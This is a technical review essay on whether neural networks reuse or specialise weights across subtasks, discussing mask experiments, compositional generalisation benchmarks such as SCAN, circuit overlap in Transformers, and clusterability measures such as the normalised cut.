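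The masks for the two sums overlapped little. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for *a* + *b*, the feedforward network's accuracy on that sum fell to 20%, but it still got 94% of the *c* + *d* problems right. Removing the weights for *c* + *d* left it with 21% on *c* + *d* and 92% on *a* + *b*. The separation was even clearer in the LSTM that saw both pairs together, which scored 2% on the sum whose weights were removed and 99–100% on the other. Presenting the pairs one after the other made little difference. These results show a double dissociation between two instances of the same operation, which was missing between addition and multiplication.

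The two sums have different connections in the input and output layers by design, so the separation might lie only there. To test this, Csordás and colleagues inverted the masks in the hidden layers alone and used a mask for the full task in the input and output layers. The remaining sum still reached 97–99% in the LSTM that saw both pairs together, but it dropped to 62% or 63% in the feedforward network. This drop more likely comes from the outer layers than from shared hidden weights. The hidden layers keep the same weights as they did under full inversion, where the remaining sum scored over 90%, but in the outer layers the full-task mask removes some connections for the remaining sum that the inverted mask would have kept.

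These networks therefore contain a second adder that works without the first one's weights. But the feedforward network also contained redundant subnetworks that could perform the same sum, so the full network may not always keep the two sums apart.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on what the network computes. However, their two tasks differ in both operations and connections, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. A network that learned two different operations with separate connections would help to separate these effects.

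Shi and colleagues trained networks on five rules that share the same inputs but have separate output units. They estimated how much removing each weight would change the output for each rule, and calculated a score that rises when each weight's influence is concentrated on fewer rules. In networks trained with a fairly strong penalty on the weights, the median score in the deepest of three hidden blocks rose from 0.516 to 0.883 between 1,000 and 5,000 passes through the training data, while the first block remained only weakly specialised. This fits the idea that weights near shared inputs serve more functions than weights near separate outputs.

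The layout of inputs and outputs cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a task with separable parts is evidently not always enough to produce a separation in the network. Without the penalty, the final scores in the three blocks were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277, so the deepest block was no more specialised than the first despite the separate outputs. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) reports a similar result for a recurrent network with two independent memory channels. The network's neurons responded to a mixture of the channels unless training also reduced the information that two groups of neurons shared.

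### One set of digits, many pixel orders

The double-addition task trains a network on both sums at once. Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a network would reuse something it had already learned. They used permuted MNIST, a series of tasks based on a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each task rearranges the pixels of every image in its own fixed way. The rearranged images look like noise to a person, but the digit classes stay the same.

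In principle, a network needs to learn only a new first layer for each task. Suppose the first layer multiplies an image *x* by a weight matrix *W*, and a new task rearranges the pixels with a permutation matrix *P*. If the new first layer is $W' = WP^{-1}$, then

$$W'(Px) = WP^{-1}Px = Wx.$$

The second layer receives the same input as before, so all the later weights can be reused unchanged. Csordás and colleagues therefore took 100% sharing in the later layers as their reference value.

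The researchers trained one network with hidden layers of 800, 800 and 64 units on 11 pixel permutations in sequence. Unlike in their other experiments, they trained the weights and the mask together. After each task, they froze the weights that the mask had kept and gave the rest new random values. The next mask could then include both frozen and free weights. They reset the first layer before every task and never froze any of it, so all its weights were free to learn the new pixel order.

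Each new task shared less than 20% of its weights with earlier tasks as long as enough free weights were available. Sharing increased only when a layer filled up, which happened first in the output layer, with only 64 × 10 = 640 connections. Once every weight in a layer is frozen, a new mask can select only old weights, so the overlap is inevitable and doesn't show that the new task uses the old digit recogniser in the same way.

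Csordás and colleagues then changed the starting masks, giving old weights a keep probability of about 0.88 and new weights one of 0.5 or about 0.27. Sharing in the later layers increased considerably with the same architecture. The researchers don't regard this as a general remedy, because one usually doesn't know in advance which weights a new problem should reuse.

### Weights for a single image class

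Sharing seems likely in image classifiers, since many classes have edges, textures and shapes in common. Csordás and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include aeroplanes, birds, ships, cats and dogs. Their main network was a small convolutional network, which applies the same set of filters at every position in an image.

They first trained a control mask on all ten classes, then ten more masks, each with a different class left out. All ten used the control mask's entries in the output layer. Otherwise, a mask could simply have cut the connections to the missing class's output unit, and the result would not have shown anything about how the network detects features.

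Leaving out a class reduced the small network's accuracy on that class by 40–60% and changed its accuracy on the other nine only slightly. Without dropout, the drop was roughly 30–40% smaller, so dropout seems to make a network depend more on class-specific weights. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network with 93% accuracy on the full dataset, the drop reached almost 100% for some classes.

These results are stronger evidence for specialisation than the arithmetic ones. The weights missing from the aeroplane mask matter for aeroplanes and hardly at all for ships, and the reverse is true of the ship mask. Without its aeroplane weights, the network tended to misclassify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which often appear against a similar blue background. It apparently still detected the blue that these classes share, but not what distinguishes an aeroplane from other objects against that background.

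If no training example shows an aeroplane, "aeroplane" is always a wrong answer, so a mask can reduce its error by removing weights that favour this answer, including weights that other classes use to some extent. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from suppressing the missing class and not from the loss of weights that only this class needs. Csordás and colleagues observed that removing the specific weights for cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa, as expected if the two classes compete. Fixing the output layer prevents the crudest form of suppression, but changes in earlier layers can still suppress the class.

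### Is routing the obstacle?

Csordás and colleagues suspect that a network learns the same sum twice because routing is difficult. Routing means moving data to another part of the network without changing its format. An ordinary layer has no separate mechanism for this, so the weights that carry a number forward also transform it, unless they have a special structure, such as a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. According to Csordás and colleagues, gradient descent rarely finds such a structure.

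Csordás and colleagues doubt that attention solves the problem. Attention is the mechanism by which a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, selects which parts of its input to combine. A Transformer can apply the same weights to several items in parallel, so it could use one multiplier for both products in *a* × *b* + *c* × *d*. But in *a* × *b* × *c*, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to take place in a later layer, which normally has different weights. Attention also selects whole vectors and cannot rearrange the numbers inside them, so it doesn't help route data between modules within a layer.

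If routing is the obstacle, making it easier should produce more reuse. Dietz and Klakow tested this with a new architecture that divides each layer's activity into equal blocks and has a component that can copy any block to another position unchanged. They compared it with ordinary feedforward networks on a single-digit version of double addition. The networks saw every combination of digits for one pair, but for the other pair they saw only combinations of a digit from 0 to 4 with one from 5 to 9. A network with one shared adder should also be able to add the remaining combinations.

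Ordinary feedforward networks of every size got 0% of these unseen problems right, where guessing would have given 10%. They did worse than guessing because of which answers each digit had appeared with in training. If the low digit always comes first, for example, a first number of 2 occurs in training only with the answers 7, 8, 9, 0 and 1. The unseen problems add a number from 0 to 4 to that 2, so their answers run from 2 to 6. The networks had learned which answers go with a 2 in that position and did not use the complete addition table they had learned for the other pair.

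The new architecture averaged 20.5% accuracy, and 25 of 240 runs reached 100%. If both figures describe the same runs, the rest averaged only about 11%, so most networks either reused the adder completely or did little better than guessing. In the most favourable configurations, 9 of 12 runs succeeded. Dietz and Klakow inferred reuse from accuracy and did not train masks, but it is hard to see how a network could solve all the unseen problems without reusing the adder. Easier routing clearly helps, but it may not explain all of the improvement, because the new component also has a built-in advantage on operations where the order of the inputs doesn't matter, such as addition. When Dietz and Klakow replaced the part responsible for this advantage, the results got worse overall.

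*CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) examines the formats directly by training networks to apply chains of functions to eight symbols. Each function is a fixed table that assigns an output symbol to each input symbol. In one version, the functions are split into two groups. Each training chain uses functions from only one group, while the test chains alternate between the groups. Training also includes every function on its own, with the same input and output encoding throughout, which should encourage a common format.

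Only 20% of runs with a standard Transformer exceeded 95% accuracy on the test chains, compared with 32% for a Transformer variant designed for compositional tasks. In a failed run, the network represented the symbol 6 differently depending on which group of functions had produced it, so a function could receive 6 in a format unlike any it had been trained on. In successful runs, each symbol had a single format. A bidirectional LSTM, which reads the chain in both directions, succeeded consistently, so not every standard architecture has this problem.

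### What if nothing rewards sharing?

A simpler explanation is that nothing in training favours sharing weights between subtasks. In double addition, for example, when the network receives only *c* and *d*, its first layer computes $W_c c + W_d d$ before the nonlinear function. It could reuse the adder for *a* and *b* if $W_c$ equalled $W_a$ and $W_d$ equalled $W_b$. This solution is simple and within the network's capacity. Csordás and colleagues built it by hand to check their method, by copying the weights for one sum over those for the other.

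Nothing in particular steers gradient descent towards a shared adder. The four matrices start with different random values, and the loss measures only whether the sums are correct. No term compares $W_c$ with $W_a$, and a second adder doesn't increase the loss if there are free weights to build it. Sharing would make better use of the training data, but gradient descent updates the weights based on the current error, not on this long-term benefit.

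The permuted MNIST experiment also did little to encourage reuse. Its masks were penalised for keeping weights, but the penalty was the same for old and new weights, so reusing an old layer incurred as much penalty as building a new one of the same size. Free weights also had an advantage, because training could adapt them to the new task while the old ones stayed frozen. When Csordás and colleagues set the starting probabilities to favour old weights, the networks shared more. That result is difficult to explain if routing alone was preventing reuse.

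Another version of the task in *CTL++* bears on this explanation because it varies how much the training data require a common format. Its functions work in two stages along two separate paths, and the test crosses from one path to the other. During training, some second-stage functions can accept results from both paths. *CTL++* points out that without these shared functions, training doesn't require a network to use the same format on both paths. Accuracy on the crossed paths reached 100% when half the functions (16 of 32) were shared and each of them had received 6 of the 8 symbols from both paths. Ordinary training can therefore produce a common format if the data require one.

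The amount of overlap required is still large for such a simple task, and many Transformer runs failed even though all the functions used the same input and output encoding. Dietz and Klakow also changed the architecture without adding any reward for sharing, and some networks then reused the adder perfectly, which an explanation based on rewards alone doesn't easily explain. The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Networks start with different formats for different inputs, ordinary training puts little pressure on them to unify those formats, and routing is hard enough that weak pressure often fails.

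If networks duplicate functions because they have spare capacity, those with less capacity should share more weights between subtasks. The arithmetic networks of Csordás and colleagues fit this expectation, as those too small for their task tended to share more weights. Béna and Goodman seem to have found the opposite. In their networks of two connected groups, each with its own digit to recognise, specialisation emerged mainly when resources were scarce. When they trained a mask to recognise one of the digits using only 5% of the network's weights, those weights were strongly concentrated in one group only if the groups were sparsely connected.

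The two findings are compatible, because scarce resources limit duplication of any kind. A network with plenty of weights can keep two adders, and two groups with plenty of connections can each process both digits. When resources run short, the adders have to merge and the groups have to divide the work. Scarcity can therefore increase sharing or specialisation, depending on which saves resources in the task.

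A direct test would be to train double-addition networks with an increasing penalty on their weights and see whether the two adders merge. Shi and colleagues trained with such a penalty, but none of their five rules occurs twice with separate inputs.

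## Mask experiments on tasks built from reusable rules

The arithmetic networks learned the same addition operation twice, although one copy would have been enough. In tasks that resemble language, duplication would do more harm, because each rule has to work with many different words. Csordás and colleagues tested for it with SCAN, a set of commands that Lake and Baroni designed. The command "jump twice and walk" becomes I_JUMP I_JUMP I_WALK. SCAN has only 13 input words and six output actions, so most of what a network must learn is the rules for combining them.

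SCAN has a simple split, which divides the commands at random, a length split, which reserves the longest outputs for testing, and an add-primitive split. In the add-primitive split, the network sees one command, such as "jump", only on its own during training, but sees "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations. It is then tested on combinations such as "jump twice". Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) note in *Compositionality decomposed* that recurrent networks did very poorly on this split too. Convolutional networks did better, but their errors followed no clear pattern, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules either.

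*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failures to real biases in the training data. "Jump" never occurs with "twice" in that data, and a network can fit it perfectly by treating "jump" as a word that always stands alone.

### Masks trained on some of the combinations

Csordás and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons for the failure on "jump twice". The network may have learned a general rule for "twice" but represent "jump" in a format that the rule can't use, because nothing in training required a compatible format. Or it may have no general rule, only separate patterns for "walk twice" and "run twice".

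A network trained only on the restricted data fails either way. Csordás and colleagues therefore trained an LSTM and a Transformer on the simple split, where "jump" appears in combinations like any other verb. These networks could already do the whole task, so a missed analogy could not be the only problem. The researchers then froze the weights, trained a mask on the training set of a restricted split, and tested the masked network on that split's held-out combinations. They did not mask the word representations, so the one for "jump" stayed intact.

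The restricted training set still uses every rule. If the network has a single routine for "twice", the mask has to keep it for "walk twice", and that routine should then also work for "jump twice". If the network uses separate weights for "jump twice", no training example for the mask uses them, so the penalty removes them.

Accuracy on the held-out combinations fell sharply. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks probably recognised patterns instead of applying reusable rules. The masked networks still did better than networks trained from the start on the restricted data, although the researchers call this advantage marginal in one sentence and significant in another.

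They also looked at which weights the mask had removed from the LSTM after training on the split that isolates "jump". The clearest change was in the output layer, which lost almost half of the weights leading to I_JUMP. They interpret this to mean that earlier layers detect various situations that call for I_JUMP, and the output layer combines these detections.

A second experiment used the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level problems written as text. One problem is to solve −719*o* + 3179*o* + 135275 = −628*o* − 777*o* for *o*, which gives −35. Csordás and colleagues chose five tasks: adding or subtracting, solving linear equations, differentiating, sorting numbers and collecting the terms of a polynomial. They trained a separate Transformer for each task on easy, medium and hard problems, then trained a mask on the easy problems alone. Accuracy on the hard problems dropped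 in all five tasks, even though both levels use the same mathematical rules. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard sets can contain easy problems, which a masked network may still solve.

### Could the mask have removed part of a general rule?

The experiments show that the network needs some weights for the held-out combinations that it doesn't need for the restricted training set. This alone doesn't establish that the network has no general rule, and I think a simple example is enough to show why.

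Suppose a network represents the current verb with four numbers, one for each verb, and carries out "twice" by copying all four numbers to the next step. This rule is general because it treats every verb the same way, but copying each number takes a separate weight. In the restricted data, the network never has to repeat "jump", so the weight that copies its number does nothing useful and the penalty removes it. The masked network then fails on "jump twice", just as it would if the full network had memorised every combination. If the network instead represented each verb as a pattern across all four numbers, "walk twice" and "run twice" could keep the same copying weights in use, and the masked network might still handle "jump twice".

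The test result therefore depends on how the network represents words as well as on how general its rules are. The network with one copying weight per verb fails by the definition of reuse in Csordás and colleagues' paper, because it repeats different verbs with different weights. This is a finding about the weights, and it doesn't imply that the network's algorithm is a collection of memorised patterns.

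A similar explanation could account for the missing I_JUMP weights. When "jump" only occurs alone, I_JUMP is always the first and only action in the output. A mask can therefore discard any weight that helps to produce I_JUMP later in a sequence, whatever kind of algorithm the full network uses. Similarly, if hard arithmetic problems contain longer numbers, a mask trained on the easy ones can discard weights that process the extra digits.

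A more general objection is also that training a mask is itself a form of learning. It searches an enormous number of subnetworks for a small one that is accurate on the restricted data. If a network contains both a general rule and a shortcut that works on those data with fewer weights, the mask will tend to keep the shortcut. Many trained networks are redundant, so this could realistically happen.

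Csordás and colleagues checked whether masking changes what a network computes. They masked only the early layers or only the late layers and left the others complete. For the Transformer trained on SCAN, accuracy fell only a little, so the masked layers remained compatible with the unmasked ones. This makes it less likely that the masks had created a new computation, but a shortcut already in the network could pass the same check.

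A later experiment shows that a subnetwork can generalise differently from its parent network. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained small Transformers from scratch to translate English into Japanese or to convert English sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". One test used such phrases with indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat"), and another with subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup"). Kumon and Yanaka then trained masks on some of these unfamiliar sentences and tested the subnetworks on others. The SCAN masks, by contrast, were never trained on the held-out combinations.

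| Task and unfamiliar pattern | Full network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect objects | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Translation, subjects | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas, indirect objects | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Logical formulas, subjects | 0.1% | 12.4% |

So a network that fails about half the time can contain a subnetwork that reaches 91% accuracy. The subnetwork generalised worse than the full network in SCAN and better here. In both cases, the direction of the change matches the data on which the researchers trained the mask. Neither kind of subnetwork reliably shows which rules the full network normally uses.

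High accuracy didn't mean that the subnetworks followed general rules, either. Kumon and Yanaka erased information about grammatical structure from the networks' internal activity. In the indirect-object test, this reduced the subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero in most cases, so it did rely on grammar. But after erasing more specific grammatical information, they concluded that it also used a second method, which did not depend on the relevant structure and which the network had acquired early in training. They argue that masks of this kind learn little by themselves, but their masks were trained on examples of the pattern being tested, so some of the improvement may still come from the mask.

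### Removing one condition from a compound rule

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, object to the SCAN inference on different grounds. They point out that Csordás and colleagues never searched for a subnetwork that performs a general operation such as "repeat". The SCAN masks show only whether the weights for one set of commands also suffice for another. Lepori and colleagues looked for the parts of a rule directly, but on other tasks.

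In one task, a network sees four images of two shapes each and has to find the odd one out. In three images, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The fourth breaks this rule. The network could compare each image with a stored template for "inside and touching", or it could detect the two conditions separately and combine the results. Lepori and colleagues call each condition a subroutine, and say a network shows structural compositionality if it implements its subroutines in separable subnetworks.

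To isolate the subroutine for "inside", the researchers freeze the trained network and train a mask on a modified task, in which an image follows the rule as long as one shape is inside the other, whether or not they touch. They then test the subnetwork on two sets of examples. In the first, the shapes in the odd image touch but neither is inside the other, so the subnetwork should find it. In the second, one shape in the odd image is inside the other without touching it, so a subnetwork that detects only "inside" should fail. They then invert the mask and repeat both tests. If the two conditions have separate weights, the results should reverse.

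The researchers applied this procedure to three pairs of visual conditions, using contact, containment and the number of shapes. They also applied it to two language tasks, in which the network had to find the odd sentence among four. In one, the rule might require both a singular subject and a singular verb. "The farmer near the parent is old" follows this rule, and "The senator to the side of the parents are young" breaks it. The other task used pronouns such as "himself" and the nouns they refer to. The subject was always the second word, so a network could detect its number without analysing grammar. Lepori and colleagues accept this because they wanted to know how a network organises two subroutines, not how it performs either one.

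The experiments tested two image classifiers (ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50) and a four-layer language model (BERT-Small). A vision Transformer was excluded because it never learned the tasks well enough. Three networks were trained for each task, and three masks were trained for each subroutine in each network.

The isolated subnetworks did better on their own condition than on the other in every combination of model and task. This alone is weak evidence, because the modified task trains the mask to ignore the other condition. Masks on networks with random weights produced the same pattern.

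Removing the subnetworks is the more informative test, and its results were mixed. In the paper's statistical analysis, the two conditions differed significantly after removal, at the 5% level, in 8 of 16 cases (3 of 6 for ResNet-50, 2 of 6 for Wide ResNet-50 and 3 of 4 for BERT-Small). The random networks behaved differently in this test. Removing a subnetwork from a random ResNet-50 reduced performance on both conditions to chance, and removing one from a random BERT-Small often harmed performance on the wrong condition. Lepori and colleagues compared trained and random networks in 10 cases and found significant differences in 7.

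Their procedure also favoured a positive result. For each network and subroutine, they tried 24 settings for mask training, varying the learning rate, the starting values and the layers to mask. Among the settings that produced an accurate subnetwork, they chose the one whose subnetwork, when removed, separated the two conditions most clearly on validation data. The final tests used different examples, so lucky validation scores alone can't explain the result. But they reused the trained networks' settings for the random networks instead of running a separate search, so some of the difference between trained and random networks may come from the selection.

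The clearest case is a ResNet-50 that had learned the rule combining containment with number. Removing either subnetwork mainly harmed the matching condition. Repeated masks for containment had an IoU of at least 0.96 in every layer, while repeated masks for number agreed much less, with IoUs from 0.13 to 0.52. When Lepori and colleagues kept only the weights shared by all three masks for each condition, the overlap between the two conditions was even lower in each layer, at 0.03 to 0.32.

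For the rule that combined contact with number, removing ResNet-50's contact subnetwork left its handling of number largely intact, but removing the number subnetwork did not clearly spare contact. Lepori and colleagues infer that contact occupies a small module while number is spread more widely. Their weight counts fit this poorly, because in two of the three networks the contact masks kept more than 30% of the weights available to them and the number masks kept less than 3%.

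Pretraining, which means training a network on a general task first, made the separation more consistent in the language model. Lepori and colleagues compared BERT-Small networks trained from scratch with ones that started from published pretrained weights. Removing subnetworks from the pretrained ones more reliably harmed only the intended condition. But two of the pretrained networks reached only about 65% on the singular pronoun task, while all the networks trained from scratch reached 100%. Pretraining made no consistent difference for the image classifiers.

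### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The experiments by Lepori and colleagues and by Csordás and colleagues measure different properties, though their conclusions seem to conflict. Lepori and colleagues, who conclude that networks often break a task into parts, test for specialisation, or whether a network uses different weights for "inside" and "touching". Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks don't learn reusable rules. Their SCAN experiment tests for reuse, or whether a network uses the same weights for "twice" after "walk" and after "jump".

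A network could easily have separable parts without reuse, or reuse without separable parts. For example, it might use separate weights for verbs and for repetition, but still have a different repetition routine for each verb. Lepori and colleagues would find separable parts in such a network, while Csordás and colleagues would find no reuse. In the odd-one-out tasks, each condition always appears in the same compound rule, so the network has no other context in which to reuse it.

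Even the evidence on specialisation is less contradictory than the two conclusions suggest. Addition and multiplication separated only partly in one arithmetic network and not at all in another, and the odd-one-out networks showed separation in about half the cases.

Lepori and colleagues also argue that a compositional system need not generalise well. They imagine a program that represents colour and shape separately but assigns a very low probability to blue objects. It might label a blue circle as a red circle, even though it has the right separate representations. They leave open how separable subnetworks relate to generalisation to new combinations, and their experiments don't test it.

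A direct test would combine the two designs: train a mask to isolate "twice" using "walk", "run" and "look", remove those weights from the full network, and check whether it fails on "jump twice" but still handles "jump" and "jump left". That result would be much better evidence for a shared rule than either experiment provides now. If the network still handled "jump twice", it would have to contain another way of repeating "jump".

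### Ten ways to edit a string

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) come closer to testing reuse because they compare operations that could share parts. They trained a Transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten operations from a dataset by Hupkes and colleagues. "Copy" returns a string unchanged, "echo" repeats its last symbol, "repeat" gives the whole string twice, and "reverse", "swap" and "shift" rearrange it. The other four combine two strings or remove one of them.

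For each operation, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of model components that accounts for a particular behaviour. Their masks selected neurons rather than weights and replaced the output of each removed neuron with its average for that operation. They tested the method on small Transformers whose circuits they already knew, and it recovered every neuron correctly.

The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could all copy a string fairly well, but the copy circuit could not perform their operations. The copy circuit was the smallest of the ten, and most of it also appeared in the other circuits. One would expect these results if the larger operations include a shared copying routine, but also if copying just requires less, since any circuit that can repeat a string must be able to transmit its symbols.

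Circuits that overlapped more were not always better at each other's tasks. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift had IoU values of 0.36 to 0.42, the highest group among the single-string operations, but did comparatively poorly on each other's tasks. Most other pairs had values between 0.20 and 0.30. Two random selections of 39% of the neurons, the size of the largest circuit, would have an IoU of about 0.24, so the lower values may be mostly due to chance. The higher values are harder to explain by chance, although circuits concentrated in the same layers will overlap more than random selections.

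Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron in either one. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform echo alone, but together they reached 78% accuracy on it. Merging the swap and reverse circuits gave 33% on shift. Merged circuits were often worse at the original tasks. Merging the reverse circuit with the swap circuit, for example, cut accuracy on reverse from 96% to 45%. The 78% result only loosely supports the idea that the network assembles operations from reusable parts, because it is not obvious why combining repeating and reversing should produce an echo of the last symbol.

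The averages also complicate comparisons between tasks. When the researchers tested the copy circuit on swap, they replaced the removed neurons' outputs with their averages from copying, which may have pushed the network towards copying. Using zeros instead gave noticeably different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour less faithfully.

### Do language models reuse components?

Studies of larger language models have found substantial overlap between tasks, but usually in components much larger than single weights. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the circuits for two tasks, completing a sentence with the right name and answering questions about the colours of objects. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads, which are units within a layer that each carry out attention separately.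 They intervened on the heads and concluded that both tasks used largely the same process.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) questions whether shared heads are good evidence of a shared algorithm. It reports that circuits made of large components overlap even for unrelated tasks, such as addition and a benchmark of reasoning questions, while circuits made of individual neurons are specific to their tasks. A head that every task requires will appear in every circuit, however little else the tasks have in common. The difference in scale also helps explain why Merullo and colleagues found the 78% overlap in GPT-2 Medium, while Csordás and colleagues found little weight sharing in their networks. A single head in GPT-2 Medium has about 260,000 weights, so two tasks can share the head and still depend on different weights inside it.

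Other work measures whether a model uses the same components when only the wording of a task changes. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined attention heads whose output can be read as words that describe the task. On average, two styles of prompt shared 73% of these heads, and the shared heads produced the same outputs in both. Similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, also shared many heads, but unrelated tasks often used different ones. The paper adds that a head used in two tasks may produce a different output in each, so counting shared heads can overstate reuse.

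*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found less consistency when it compared the connections between components. Circuits for variants of the same task had an average IoU between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of variation. For some pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit worked adequately on the other. If circuits for one task can differ this much, a moderate overlap between the circuits for two tasks is hard to interpret without measuring the overlap within each task.

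*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected attention heads using a task written in symbols, then intervened on the same heads in a version written in ordinary language. The heads also affected the answers in the second version, which supports partial reuse. But both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads may process the answer rather than the evidence for it. The same problem arose with addition and multiplication, which share inputs and outputs.

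## Evidence from connection patterns and from networks built to be modular

A mask experiment starts with a function and searches for the weights that perform it. Some researchers instead start with the connections. They divide a network into groups of strongly connected neurons and then test what each group does, so they don't have to choose a task in advance. Others build or train a network to have separate groups and check whether different functions end up in different groups.

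### Clusters in ordinary networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight between them, so a large negative weight counts as much as a large positive one. A standard algorithm, spectral clustering, divides the neurons into groups (12 in the main experiments). The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how cleanly the groups separate:

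$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links between group $X_i$ and the rest of the network. The volume, $\text{vol}(X_i)$, adds up the strengths of every group member's links, so a link between two members counts twice. A lower n-cut means a more clusterable network.

Suppose a network has two pairs of neurons. The link within each pair has strength 1, and a single link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs. Each pair has a volume of 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1, so the n-cut is 0.1/2.1 + 0.1/2.1, or about 0.095. Splitting off one of the neurons that has no link to the other pair would be a worse division, with an n-cut of 1/1 + 1/3.2, or about 1.31.

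If we pick a group at random and then pick one of its neurons' links in proportion to strength, the chance that the link leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups. In the example, this chance is about 5%. In untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4, so the chance was about 86%.

A low n-cut can arise simply because a few weights are much larger than the rest. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and compared the trained network with the shuffled ones. They trained five networks under each condition, and these are some of the results:

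| Network and training | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Networks more clusterable than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
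| Same, with dropout and pruning | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional network, CIFAR-10, with dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

A multilayer perceptron is a feedforward network in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. These networks were consistently more clusterable than chance, and more so with dropout and pruning, which removed 90% of the weights. But even in the fourth row, about 70% of a typical group's link strength leads out of the group, so the groups are not separate.

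The results for convolutional networks are mixed. The small network passed the shuffle test reliably only when trained without pruning and with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. The larger one passed only with both dropout and pruning. Filan and colleagues also tested six published classifiers trained on ImageNet. Each was more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions, but some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, against 4.185 after shuffling, so nearly all of its apparent clusterability comes from its architecture and the overall distribution of its weights.

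Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters come from computations that can run in parallel. To test this, they put two digits side by side in one image and trained networks to output the last digit of their sum. In the control task, the two digits were always the same and the network only had to name the digit. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below its shuffled average in the addition task and only 0.11 below it in the control. With pictures of clothing in place of digits, the difference between the tasks nearly disappeared (0.41 against 0.35).

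The clusters are harder to interpret because they can also appear in networks that only memorise. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels, which a network can only memorise. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, to about the same degree as networks trained on digits. With 60,000 random images, too many to memorise, the effect disappeared. Clusters therefore seem to result from learning, but they can form without the network learning any subtasks or general rules.

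### What the clusters do

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters have distinct functions. They split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. If a cluster performs a subtask that the network needs and no other part can perform, removing it should reduce accuracy more than removing a random group. They called this importance. They also expected the neurons in a cluster to respond to related features, which they called coherence.

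More clusters were highly important than one would expect by chance, but the average importance of a cluster varied by network. On average, removing a cluster did less damage than removing a random group in the larger network trained on CIFAR-10, but more damage in VGG-16, which was trained on ImageNet.

Hod and colleagues measured the coherence of clusters in two main ways. First, they checked whether removing a cluster harmed some image classes much more than others. In every network they tested this way, removing a cluster harmed the classes more evenly, on average, than removing a random group of neurons. Second, they generated an image to activate each cluster as strongly as possible, and did the same for random groups. In the ImageNet networks, clusters responded roughly 10–20% more strongly to their images than random groups did to theirs. So neurons in a cluster tend to respond to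 related features, but those features don't correspond to particular classes.

This contrasts with the mask experiments on CIFAR-10, in which Csordás and colleagues found weights that mattered mainly for a single class. Both results can be right if the weights specific to a class are spread across clusters, where a search that starts with connections would miss them.

Hod and colleagues recommend using their tests to select groups for closer study. The tests don't identify the subtask a cluster performs, so they can't establish that the cluster is a functional module.

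### Pruning, scale and the right baseline

Zach Robertson summarised the clustering results in 2021 for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research. He thought the experiments were well designed but pointed out that the strongest results came from pruned networks, and pruning is not common practice. He also suspected that the result partly followed from pruning itself, because pruning removes links and could almost be defined in terms of clusterability.

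One of the paper's authors replied that sparsity alone doesn't guarantee clusters, because some graphs, called expander graphs, have very few links but are still hard to divide. The author conceded that the standard examples don't have the layout of a neural network. A stronger argument in the reply was that pruned networks were more clusterable than the same networks with their weights shuffled, which are just as sparse. Filan and colleagues also ran a stricter test, shuffling only the weights that had survived pruning and leaving the connections in place. The trained networks they examined were still more clusterable than the shuffled versions, so the values of the remaining weights matter too.

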